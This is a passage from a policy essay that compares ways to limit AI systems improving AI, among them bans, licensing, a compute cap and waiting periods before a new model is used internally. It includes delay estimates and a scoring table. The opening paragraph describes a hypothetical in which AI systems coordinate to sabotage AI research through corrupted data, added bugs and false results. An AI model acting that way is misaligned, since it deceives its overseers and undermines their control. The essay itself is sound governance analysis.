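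The third claim is the shakiest. Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code or predict the behaviour of exact copies, and because there would be few of them at first. They might even corrupt data, add bugs and produce false results to stop people from improving AI. Salib presents this as a way AI systems might save humanity from superintelligence, but it is also the kind of sabotage that supporters of the ban fear. If an AI solved alignment before people did, it would no longer have a reason to wait, and its successors would share its goals instead of ours.

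All three claims have to hold. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51%. Salib concludes only that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely", and says that his argument does not count against careful regulation. The argument gives companies no reason to hold back, so at most it reduces the urgency of the draft clause's second paragraph, which covers agents that start such work unasked.

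### Banning unsupervised work, or licensing it

A narrower ban would forbid only the unsupervised development of frontier models. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but even he might accept this ban, since it is close to the far end of his spectrum. Going by Anthropic's August figures, it would have almost no drawbacks today, but it would also change nothing. Later, a company could comply by paying someone to watch, unless the law also required a person who could explain the methods.

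A licence would let a regulator decide case by case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Independent testers would check models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model's release. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too, which matters more for successors than blocking release.

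He also points out that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, and he thinks a strict law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Refusing a licence also keeps a model from every customer, including those who would have used it safely.

Another difficulty is what standard to apply. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and gives 1% a month as an example of a limit. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%:

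$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 0.42$$

By comparison, the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Project admits that its own limit is enormously high, but even that limit may be hard to meet, and nobody can measure the risk precisely. A government could also use risk estimates against a company it disliked.

### Capping computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a cap on all computing used for research that makes models more capable, whether people or AI systems do the work. Auditors would not have to settle who had the idea, which is the hardest problem with the Californian version. In their example, a company cuts this research from 66% of its computing to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

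Each company would log every job, with its owner, its code and data, and any agent that started it. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of 30 or so randomly chosen projects that it had not counted towards the cap. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, so they would count anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

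That simplicity has two drawbacks. An engineer who, without help from AI, finds a cheaper way to train a model would use up the allowance just as an agent would, and scaffold edits would barely count towards it.

### Waiting before use

A waiting period would let a company build a new model but not immediately use it to build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to lengthen the wait. Anthropic has said it will try a shorter version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

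annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a neat way to settle when the wait begins. The developer sends an auditor the fingerprint of a saved version's weights, and may use that version inside the company only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. Further training of the same model does not count as use. The rule would cover a model family once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency. The starting date is then a matter of record, although "substantially more capable" is still open to argument.

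The gain from waiting is smaller than it sounds, because research continues with the previous model. If there are $n$ generations, each with a wait of $w$ days, and research with the old model runs at a fraction $s$ of the speed possible with the new one, the total delay is roughly

$$n \times w \times (1 - s)$$

Suppose there are six generations, with a 60-day wait for each, and the old model is 70% as useful as the new one. The delay is $6 \times 60 \times 0.3 = 108$ days, rather than the full 360. If the old model were 95% as useful, the delay would be 18 days. The rule therefore causes the most delay when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when people have most reason to worry. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores how gains compound, but forecasters with a more detailed model get similar results.

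| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's single training delay of at least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
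| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| A 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
| A 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* |

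Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model, so a mistake in it would affect both sets of results. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic did not stop its other research, so the January run can presumably use better methods than a November run would have. Whatever it did for security, the delay seems to have gained very little time. The estimate is two to three days, which Lifland suspects is slightly too low.

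The 14-day wait would do more, since it would apply to each new model. Häggström still finds it absurdly short and thinks the only safe course is to stop. Amodei wrote in September that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated for a much longer wait are only about a third of a year. The experiment could be more useful as a test of whether a company can keep its best model away from its own researchers for two weeks and prove that it did so.

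### Should only the leader wait?

Howard proposes that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. This is like a waiting period for one company. In the thread that Willison reproduces, Howard says that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no single company would gain a dangerous advantage.

Howard's first point doesn't follow. A company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one and take the lead, and the old leader could then do the same. They could keep overtaking each other indefinitely while obeying the rule. It would also be hard to say who was leading, since rankings can depend on the test setup, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores do. Howard's second point is stronger, because the rule would stop a company from pulling further ahead by using a model that nobody else had.

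The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests a way to get some of that benefit without ranking anyone. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he would start Amodei's 60-day clock only when a model is released to the public. He argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not trust that model to build its successor. However, a company in a hurry might release a model too early just to start the clock.

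### Comparing the six rules

The scores below run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for cost means a rule would hardly affect harmless use. They are judgments, and another reader could reasonably score most of them a point higher or lower. The licence is the one in the draft clause, and the cap is Dean and Larsen's.

| Rule | Clarity | Ease of checking | Test cases it reaches | Cost to harmless use |
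|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 2: covers nearly everything, but definitions of "agent" differ | 1: most violations are brief, cheap and look like ordinary programming | Subagents, new agents' prompts and rewritten scaffolds; fine-tuned and new models once they have a loop | 1: outlaws everyday coding tools |
| Ban on unsupervised frontier development | 2: "unsupervised" could mean without approval, review or understanding | 2: large runs are visible, but supervision takes logs and interviews to prove | Whole development programmes | 5: companies do not yet work this way |
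| Cap on computing power | 3: the limit is a number, but what counts towards it is debatable | 3: auditors can compare logs with chips, with some error | Fine-tuning, training data, training methods and whole programmes, at covered companies | 3: frees chips for customers but also limits human researchers |
| Waiting period | 4: a filed fingerprint fixes the date, though not which models are covered | 3: auditors can read a new model's logs, but a company could run it on hidden chips | Training data, training methods and whole programmes for frontier models, during the wait | 4: customers can use the model at once if the company releases it |
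| Licence | 3: a developer can ask in advance, but the answer depends on a regulator | 3: licensees can open their records, but small unlicensed projects are hard to find | Whole programmes, and perhaps long searches for better scaffolds | 2: delays or refusals affect every user of a model |
| Duty to report only | 4: a developer can report doubtful cases without penalty | 3: auditors can compare reports with logs, but omissions are hard to spot | All seven, as totals; it forbids none | 4: some paperwork and exposure of trade secrets |

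Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because they leave out how much danger each rule would prevent. The duty to report scores well partly because it doesn't stop anything, but most of the other rules depend on it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period needs audited records of all of a company's computing, since the company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

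The cap and the waiting period also work well together. The AI Futures Project expects a constant cap to cause most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, and a waiting period to slow progress more once AI is stronger. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the cap alone to be about as good as the waiting period or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

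In September the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, does not define the limit or say who would decide when the research is done. A cap or a waiting period at a few companies could probably start soonest, since neither requires a new definition of "agent" and auditors could begin with the companies' existing records. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware for verifying a later deal between the United States and China.

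Nearly all of this would happen at frontier developers. If a small firm had an AI fine-tune an open model into an agent that could work alone for days, the firm would break the full ban, but the cap, the waiting period and the ban on unsupervised frontier development would not apply to it. The licence would cover the firm only if the threshold fell far enough to include students' projects too.
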